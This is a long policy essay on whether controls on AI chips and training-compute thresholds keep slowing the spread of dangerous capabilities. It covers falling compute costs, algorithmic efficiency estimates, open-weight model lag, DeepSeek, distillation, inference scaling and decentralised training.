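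### Computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more computing power each year between early 2023 and late 2025, after inflation, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman 2024), also from Epoch, gave a lower estimate.

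The recent growth was uneven. The amount of compute a dollar could buy rose by only about 6 per cent per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one large jump cannot establish a steady rate, but both estimates show a substantial improvement.

Epoch measures performance with the same processing-power score that the American export rules use, which leaves out memory and network speed. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. A newcomer would usually have to pay Nvidia's much higher margin.

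The same figures show how export controls affected prices in China. In early 2025, a dollar spent on the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to fit within the American limits, bought about a third as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100. At 49 per cent a year, it takes almost three years of price improvement to make up that difference. (For inference, the H20 was better value than this suggests.)

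There are also far more chips in the world. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the total passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and that this growth has slowed to about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

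Losing a small share of the chips matters more when the stock is this large. A cluster of 29,000 H100s, about 0.2 per cent of a stock of 15 million, could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. If 1 per cent of the stock went missing, whoever had those chips could build five such clusters.

Cheaper chips have not yet spread large-scale computing evenly around the world, however. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips made there.

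### How much less computation algorithms need

Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by how much training compute developers need to match an earlier result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this measure to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, developers could match its performance with one forty-fourth of the computation, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Hardware improved by a factor of 11 over the same period if it followed Moore's law, and the two gains multiply.

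For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a rate of nearly 3x a year. (A rate of 3x means that a developer needs a third as much compute a year later.)

Ho tried a different method the following year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute as follows:

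C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same C with less compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Three generations of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The researchers distrusted the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and they give an overall range of 1x to 50x.

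The highest of the recent estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, its author fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median trend line, and by 60x a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author still expected only about 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2x to 200x.

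### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different years and different parts of training. The 2024 study used models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's estimate includes later stages, in which developers now teach models to reason through problems. Those stages have improved models a great deal since 2024, so including them should raise the estimate.

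The estimates also draw on different models. MIRI tracks whichever developer has matched an old result with the least compute, while the 6x estimate is based on the most capable models of each year, whose developers may care more about performance than about saving compute. When Ho and colleagues looked instead at the models with the best algorithms and data for their time, their central estimate rose to 9x.

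Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, since an old method can reach it with somewhat more compute. A hard target has the opposite effect, because an old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, or might never reach it. Developers may also train models for the tests, which makes a cheap new model look closer to an expensive old one than it is in ordinary use.

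Some of the agreement between the lower estimates may be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 result beside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3x that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that his 2024 method treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time, and reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. His best guess for all training is nevertheless about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2x to 50x.

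The source of the savings also matters for the erosion argument. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose savings grow with scale, the switch to Transformers and the discovery that developers should use more training text relative to the size of the model.

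If this is right, large developers gain more from better algorithms than small ones do, and a government that limits the size of a developer's cluster also limits how much that developer gains from better algorithms. But the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating to 10<sup>23</sup>, a hundred thousand times as much. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates advances that depend on large amounts of compute from those that do not, and criticises earlier estimates for ignoring the difference.

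Better training data is another possible source of improvement. Epoch AI thinks it accounts for much of the improvement, which would help explain how models got better so quickly while their basic design changed little. Small developers can use better data too, if they can get it.

MIRI's approach comes closest to measuring what a regulator needs to know, which is the least compute anyone needs to reproduce a known capability. It is also the most likely to give odd results, because each trend line passes through only a few models. Epoch AI mentions lines of this type that implied an implausible rate of 30,000x a year. A regulator could reasonably plan for anything from 3x to 16x a year, though a result outside that range would not be surprising.

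### From 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to a small cluster

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If efficiency improves at a constant rate *r*, the time until someone can reproduce it with a smaller amount of compute is:

t = ln(C<sub>0</sub> / C<sub>1</sub>) / ln r

C<sub>0</sub> is the original compute, C<sub>1</sub> is the smaller amount, and *t* is in years. If the required compute falls 3x a year, the *t* for a fall to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. The table also shows how long until 1,000 H100s, and then 16, could do the job in 100 days at the speed assumed in the earlier examples.

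| Efficiency gain per year | Below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1,000 chips are enough | 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 6.8 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 16x | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |

In this example, the compute needed for the capability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the main European threshold within about two years, unless legislators lowered the thresholds. Once 1,000 chips were enough, satellites and electricity records would do little to help find the cluster.

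The dollar cost falls faster than the amount of compute required, because chips improve too. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the original run would cost about $140 million. After three years of hardware gains at 49 per cent a year, the same capability would cost about $1.6 million with algorithmic gains of 3x a year, or about $200,000 with gains of 6x a year, and a criminal group could afford either amount.

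The last column of the table is the least reliable because it assumes that the same rate continues while the compute shrinks by a factor of 1,800. If many improvements work best in large training runs, progress towards 16 chips will be slower than the table suggests. Money is also not the only obstacle, since Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are a difficult engineering problem and need skilled researchers. The calculation still supports the claim that a fixed capability becomes affordable to many more people within a few years, even at the lowest rate in the table.

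### Wider access and better frontier models

Pilz and colleagues accept that access widens. They answer the erosion argument by arguing that the biggest developers benefit from the same improvements and use them to move further ahead.

They express this with two functions. A developer spends *i* dollars, the hardware turns the money into a number of operations, and the algorithm turns the operations into performance, *p*:

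p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

When hardware or algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same performance for less money, which is called the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as before gets better performance, which is called the performance effect.

In one illustration, a large company, a smaller company and an individual all keep their budgets constant. The large company is the first to train a model with a new capability. As training costs fall, the smaller company can do the same, and eventually so can the individual. By then, the large company's models can do much more. A government that watches only the large company would therefore see each dangerous capability when it first appeared, but would later lose control over who could reproduce it.

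The results in Ho and colleagues (2025) allow a rough estimate of how quickly a developer with a constant budget would fall behind the frontier. The capability score of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Better algorithms and data alone would have raised it by about 0.30 a year with compute held fixed. A developer with a constant budget would also gain about 0.07 from cheaper chips, for a total of about 0.37 a year, or two thirds of the progress at the frontier.

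A constant budget buys only about 1.5 times as much computation each year, but the leaders keep spending more, so the gap would widen. The training compute of notable models has roughly quadrupled each year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total computing power did too in 2024 and 2025. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which is more than threefold a year.

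AI companies need chips for experiments and to serve customers, so more compute does not always go into larger training runs. Epoch AI notes a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute. Developers without the largest clusters may find it easier to keep up during such periods.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements made little practical difference and smaller developers could catch up. Some dangerous tasks may have a similar ceiling. A model that can already guide someone through making a known pathogen remains just as dangerous when a rival builds a better one.

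Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is to know about or limit the most advanced systems of the day. A fixed-capability target is to keep a particular ability, such as breaking into a power grid, away from people who would misuse it. She thinks chip export controls can realistically reduce the number of organisations that can build world-class clusters, but are useless for stopping somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

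The argument that falling compute costs erode export controls is therefore strong when the controls are meant to deny someone a fixed capability, but weak when they are meant to limit who can train frontier models. Export controls can fail to keep last year's abilities from a terrorist group and still limit how many companies in China can train next year's best model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

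The calculation so far assumes that people train their own models. They often don't need to, because some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a better measure than training cost of how quickly capabilities spread.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to newer data. That is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening.

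Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and found that public tests understate the gap by a factor of almost two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the true lag is closer to eight months than four.

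The compute requirement would still take longer than eight months to fall tenfold, whether it falls 3x, 6x or even 16x a year. The open-weight developers are well-funded companies with large clusters, so their models reach the public long before a small group could train anything similar. A person who wants an existing capability doesn't have to pay for training, because the few companies that publish weights have already done so.

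Chip controls can still affect the lag by slowing down Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, Chinese developers would need about a year and a half to make up a fourteenfold shortage of compute through better algorithms alone.

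AI developers have been much closer in capability than the sizes of their data centres would suggest. One reason is that no developer always uses a whole data centre for a single training run, so the gap between actual runs may be smaller than the gap between sites. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives three other ways for a company with less compute to catch up: find better algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or use their models to help train its own. The last two depend on the leaders staying ahead, so they are more useful for following the leaders than for overtaking them.

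One observer's forecast suggests that the four-month lag could grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising money, perhaps from late 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. It also predicts that closed developers will learn from how customers use their products, which companies that only publish weights cannot easily do.

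### DeepSeek's training costs

People who argue that chip controls have failed most often cite DeepSeek. In December 2024 the Chinese company published the weights of its V3 model and reported that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China, with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

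The amount of computation is plausible. V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training would have taken about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could have done this in two months at about a third of their peak speed.

The argument was mostly about what the $5.6 million left out. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. The two numbers do not contradict each other, because the larger one covers equipment for many projects over several years. It also depends on guesses about how many chips the company had.

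In September 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. This covered only the last stage of training, not the cost of V3, though some headlines reported it as the cost of the whole model. OpenAI had also said it had evidence that DeepSeek used the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had paid for part of DeepSeek's progress.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 cost roughly what the trend predicted. He said Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that with costs falling about 4x a year, someone was bound to train a similar model for much less within a year. He also thought V3 was not quite as good as Sonnet. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls, but his explanation fits independent estimates of algorithmic progress.

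The total cost is the right figure for judging whether a Chinese company could have caught up without large resources, and by that measure DeepSeek appears to have needed a great deal of money and thousands of good chips. The $5.6 million figure is a better estimate of what it would cost someone else to repeat the work, because DeepSeek described its methods and an imitator could skip many of the failed experiments.

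The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* takes DeepSeek as evidence that a group seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons no longer needs a cloud provider, which might notice or block the misuse. It is right that such a group could avoid monitoring, but it underestimates the hardware needed. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so the full model needs a server with several high-end chips. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that capabilities are also spreading to models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on cheap equipment and which rules based on high training compute would miss.

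### What a delay could be used for

A control on chips may be worth having even if it can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer discovering the capability and people who would misuse it gaining access. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to make society harder to attack before it ends.

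To prepare for cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the operators of power grids and other essential services what to expect and helping them fix their systems. Companies could use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers get models as good. Governments could plan how the economy would recover from a large attack.

Toner's suggestions for countering biological threats include screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Most of these do not need AI. She says she is no expert in either field and offers the lists only as a sketch.

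She would lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the models for a limited time, for instance by keeping the weights of the most advanced ones private for months or years. She would also improve forecasting, so that preparation starts before the capability exists. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported, in its safety document for Deep Research, that its models were close to being able to do this.

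Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the year after Pilz and colleagues. They argue that limiting who develops and receives AI becomes less practical as developers multiply, and also prevents useful applications. They want governments to reduce the harm that a given spread of AI would cause, as well as trying to slow the spread.

### How much time chip controls buy

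The formula for erosion also gives the length of the delay a control causes. Suppose an export control leaves a company with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would make up for this in 2.1 years, while progress of 16x a year would do so in 10 months. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay from the same control, just when governments would have more new capabilities to prepare for.

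Chinese buyers of the H20 paid about three times as much per unit of computing power as buyers of the H100. With algorithms improving sixfold a year and chips improving by 49 per cent a year, a company with a fixed budget could offset the higher price in about six months.

These delays apply only to training a model. Once a good open-weight model has a capability, terrorists and criminals can use it without training their own, so defenders have only until then to prepare. Open-weight models currently seem to be four to eight months behind the best closed model. In that time, hospitals could buy masks and software companies could fix many flaws, but other defenses, such as a universal flu vaccine, have been in development for decades.

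Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short. If AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, she is pessimistic about how society would fare. Someone could also find a way to make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave no warning. Some attacks may be so much easier than defence that extra time does not help. Pilz and colleagues worry about this in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for something that a weaker one had helped to design.

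Export controls also don't require anyone to use the time they provide to prepare. They restrict what Nvidia may sell, but they don't make hospitals buy masks. The English government did not prepare for the end of licensing, and ministers came to rely on other methods only after the Licensing Act had lapsed. They had room to learn from failure because a single pamphlet seldom did irreversible damage, but an engineered virus might.

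The controls also impose a burden of their own, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns against underestimating. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it has worked as well as it has because bomb-makers need enriched uranium. An AI regime aimed at a fixed capability would have to cover more people every year as the necessary equipment shrank. Toner makes the same objection to permanent controls, which she thinks would be ineffective and invasive.

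A short delay avoids much of that burden. Export controls on large orders of advanced chips affect few buyers, and a company can keep its model's weights private for a year without the police inspecting anybody's computer. The case for these measures is reasonable if governments use the time to build defences they can finish within months, and start the slower ones before a dangerous model exists. It is much weaker if they treat the delay as the solution.

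Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is less confident that society could adapt to systems that escape human control, and she sees more value in tracking the largest clusters to address that danger. A few years in which only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models might give researchers time to learn how to control those models, or governments time to agree on limits.

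American policymakers have not settled which of these delays the export controls are meant to produce. Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the controls' goal, partly because politicians could support anything that hurt China without saying what it should achieve. If the goal is to keep Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, a four-month gap between open and closed models is disappointing, though it might have been smaller without the controls. If the goal is instead to give American hospitals and power companies time to prepare, the length of the gap matters less than what they have done in that time.

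## Whether dangerous capabilities will still need large clusters

A chokepoint can fail even while the controlled input is still scarce and expensive, if people can do without it. Authors without a press could turn only to scribes, who were far too slow. People without a large cluster have better ways to get a capable AI model. They can copy a finished model, train a small one on a stronger model's answers, do more of the computation after training, or pool chips in many places.

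### Copying a model and printing a book

Every printed copy used press time and paper, so a second thousand copies took as long to print as the first. If the printers had put the type back in the case, a compositor also had to reset the text. Limits on presses therefore affected every new edition, and searchers who missed the first edition could still prevent the second.

A trained model is a file. DeepSeek's V3 is roughly 700 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to transfer at one gigabit per second. Anyone who receives the file can pass it on, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

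A control on training can therefore act only before the model exists. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, officials cannot step in later, as they could when a printer set a book's next edition. The control also depends on factors unrelated to chips, such as how well a company guards its network.

Running a model still requires chips, so chip controls can limit how much people use a model at any one time even after it has spread, but they can't stop a small group from using it.

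### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves computation because the model learns how to work through a problem from those answers instead of finding a method by trial and error.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and gave the other extensive practice with automatic feedback but none of R1's answers. The copy trained on R1's examples solved 73 per cent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, and the other solved 47 per cent.

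Distillation can take very few chips. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in an unregistered cluster. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, released less than five months earlier, at competition mathematics.

The 26 minutes don't include training the model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from. Alibaba said it had trained that generation of models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model of this size on all 18 trillion would have taken about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly more than V3 took. Google had also paid to train the teacher model. The group needed only 16 chips because two large companies had already done the expensive training and let others use the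 results.

Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model. A company that offers its model only online can refuse customers it suspects of collecting answers for training, but it loses that power once it publishes the weights.

A developer might go further by using a model as its own teacher. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how this worked for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind had the program choose moves by searching through many possibilities, trained it to choose the same moves without searching, and repeated the process over 29 million games. With search, the final version was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it was rated 3,055, so much of its strength still came from computation during the game.

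Ord thinks the same process might improve language models quickly, but in October 2025 he knew of no company that had made it work. Go is better suited to this kind of training because every game ends with a clear winner.

### Using more compute when a model runs

Language models can also perform better with more computation during use. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and a developer can have it make many attempts and choose the best.

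Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much compute per answer improves performance about as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP uses 10,000 times more compute per answer and so performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>, which is 1,000 times as much training compute. This is within the estimated range, since four tenfold increases would be equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times as much pre-training.

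The estimate is limited because gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in compute. Developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The method works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. It should help less when a problem requires a fact the model never learned.

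A single hard question does not need a large cluster even at this rate. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from V3 takes about 7.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. If each H100 performs 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second when running a model, sixteen of them could do 10,000 times as much work in about eight minutes. This assumes a quarter of the speed used earlier for training, because chips spend more time waiting for memory when running a model.

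Different data centres can also handle different questions without exchanging anything, so the owner does not need all the chips in one place. Ord concludes that monitoring of large sites, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls would all become less effective at controlling who has advanced AI.

Ord is probably right about monitoring, but his case on export controls is weaker. These controls limit the total number of chips a country can buy, wherever it puts them. Ord argues that if performance depends on computation at the time of use, it matters less who has the weights and more who has the chips. A country short of chips would then have trouble using good models widely as well as training them. American controls were slow to reflect this, as H20 sales showed.

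If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks, so a stolen model is worth much less to a commercial rival, who has to pay to run it. But someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers. Ord accepts that this danger could grow, because more models would become good enough for the purpose if given enough time.

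Ord's conclusions became more cautious over 2025. In February, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he wrote that rapid growth in run-time compute would lower the importance of open-weight models. By October he had changed this to "somewhat lower". Both versions depend on most new compute going into running models rather than training them. He also considers the opposite case, in which companies use the extra compute to produce training data. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for the later stages of training Grok 4 as for pre-training, and all of it counts towards a compute threshold.

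### Training across distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes big companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who train a model together over the internet. Slow connections are a problem for both, because chips training one model have to combine their updates to the weights, usually after every step, and links between cities carry far less data than links inside a building.

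DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic between sites by having each one take many training steps alone and then share only the total change in its weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is roughly equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to match its performance.

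Large companies have the resources to train a model across several sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the other sites keep training when one fails. It matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The results for more than a million chips come from simulated hardware failures, and the real experiments used thousands of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

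Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Connecting the sites would require 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and some switches, at a cost of about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Companies would still generally prefer one campus, because long links can fail and every extra site needs its own permits.

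Dividing a run in this way would not make it harder to find. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw about 300 megawatts, eight times as much as a cluster of 29,000 chips, and even that cluster would be easy to find. But inspectors would have more sites to visit, and possibly more governments to ask for permission.

Volunteer projects are harder to watch but far smaller. The largest well-documented one trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At least 70 participants took part, with up to 20 contributing at any one time. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold and waited only about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work. The model scored about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023.

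The project expected each of these participants to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. One such server has slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so each participant would have exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used mostly consumer hardware. They split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, so that each machine held only one stage and no participant had the complete weights. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, and the run continued through 607 departures and 669 arrivals. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63 per cent as much text as a central cluster of H100s. The run took about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which 19 H100s in one room could have completed in the same time.

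0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, says it had already trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. It cites a published research paper about the training, which used a method the company developed with China Mobile for connections of 1 gigabit per second. The parameter count alone does not show whether the run used more compute than Covenant-72B.

### How soon volunteer projects could reach the legal thresholds

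Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of the main European threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. Epoch AI found that the compute used by the largest projects that train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used by the largest training runs of any kind had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the internet projects would catch up with the largest runs in five to six years.

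The recent runs suggest slower growth. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from late 2024, took 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Covenant-72B, about 15 months later, took eight times as much. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the companies' growth. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if compute grows between fivefold and 20-fold a year, a volunteer project would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one to two years after March 2026, and 10<sup>26</sup> after about two to three.

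Growth also depends on finding enough people with chips. Epoch AI compares these projects with Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power to complete a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network, with some $30 billion of equipment, suggests that such projects could grow much larger, but the owners of that equipment expect to be paid. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will match the leading companies this decade.

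A law that counts operations applies whether the chips are in one place or many. Sastry and colleagues likewise use "cluster" for any computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. But such a law is hard to enforce when the chips are dispersed, as print controls were when London printers divided a pamphlet among several shops.

The projects so far have had organisers a court could find. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, a single gatekeeper program admitted every machine, and Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. A government could give orders to organisations like these, but it would have more trouble with a project that had no organiser in any country willing to cooperate.

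### The largest clusters in 2026

The leading companies have meanwhile kept building larger sites. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s. Epoch AI's data-centre project estimated the site's power capacity at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. The chips could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in just over two days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or in under five days at 20 per cent.

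| Training run or site | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, the run in *Agora* | 330 machines, mostly consumer | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time, with 8 or more B200s each | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | One company's cluster | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
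| Colossus 2, if wholly used for 100 days | 550,000 GB200s and GB300s | 2–4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

Companies would not spend this much if they thought they could get the same results from a few servers, though a single training run does not necessarily use a whole site. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, so Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect several.

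Chinese developers have also relied on scale. The food-delivery company Meituan said it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Nobody had independently verified this. If the claim is true, Meituan did not need Nvidia's chips but still needed a very large cluster, so the Chinese government could find and regulate the cluster even though Washington could not.

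### Chips for running many agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make chips matter more. An agent that runs a model like V3 and writes 50 tokens a second without pause would need 3.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, so an H100 at the running speed assumed above could support 27 agents. A thousand agents would need about 37 chips, and a million would need 37,000, more than the 100-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use.

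If every agent used 100 times more computation to get better results, a million agents would need 3.7 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's stock in January 2026. The calculation leaves out the computation agents need to read documents, and later models may need more or less computation per token than V3.

A company that wanted to replace a large workforce, or a state that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once, would need many chips, though they would not all have to be in one building. A small group could still run hundreds of agents on a few servers, so chip controls do more to limit the scale of an operation than to prevent it.

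### How far to keep relying on compute

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is closer to the published measurements than the view of some sceptics that large clusters have already lost their importance. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, claims that decentralised training has overcome every major objection to its feasibility, cost and scale. The article says the 8-billion-parameter run used thousands of processors, whereas Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributing machines, and it does not mention how small the run was.

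Sceptics have a better argument in run-time compute, which training thresholds do not count. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) identifies three gaps that run-time compute creates in rules centred on training, and proposes a reform for each.

Ord would still keep the thresholds, because he expects the most capable models to keep using a lot of training compute, and those models also benefit from extra reasoning at run time. He suggests that regulators test models with plenty of run-time compute. They could also add a lower threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for models that developers have prepared for long reasoning, but he warns that this would make a simple rule less clear. European officials can already act directly on a model's abilities, while California's law limits officials there to criteria based on compute and revenue.

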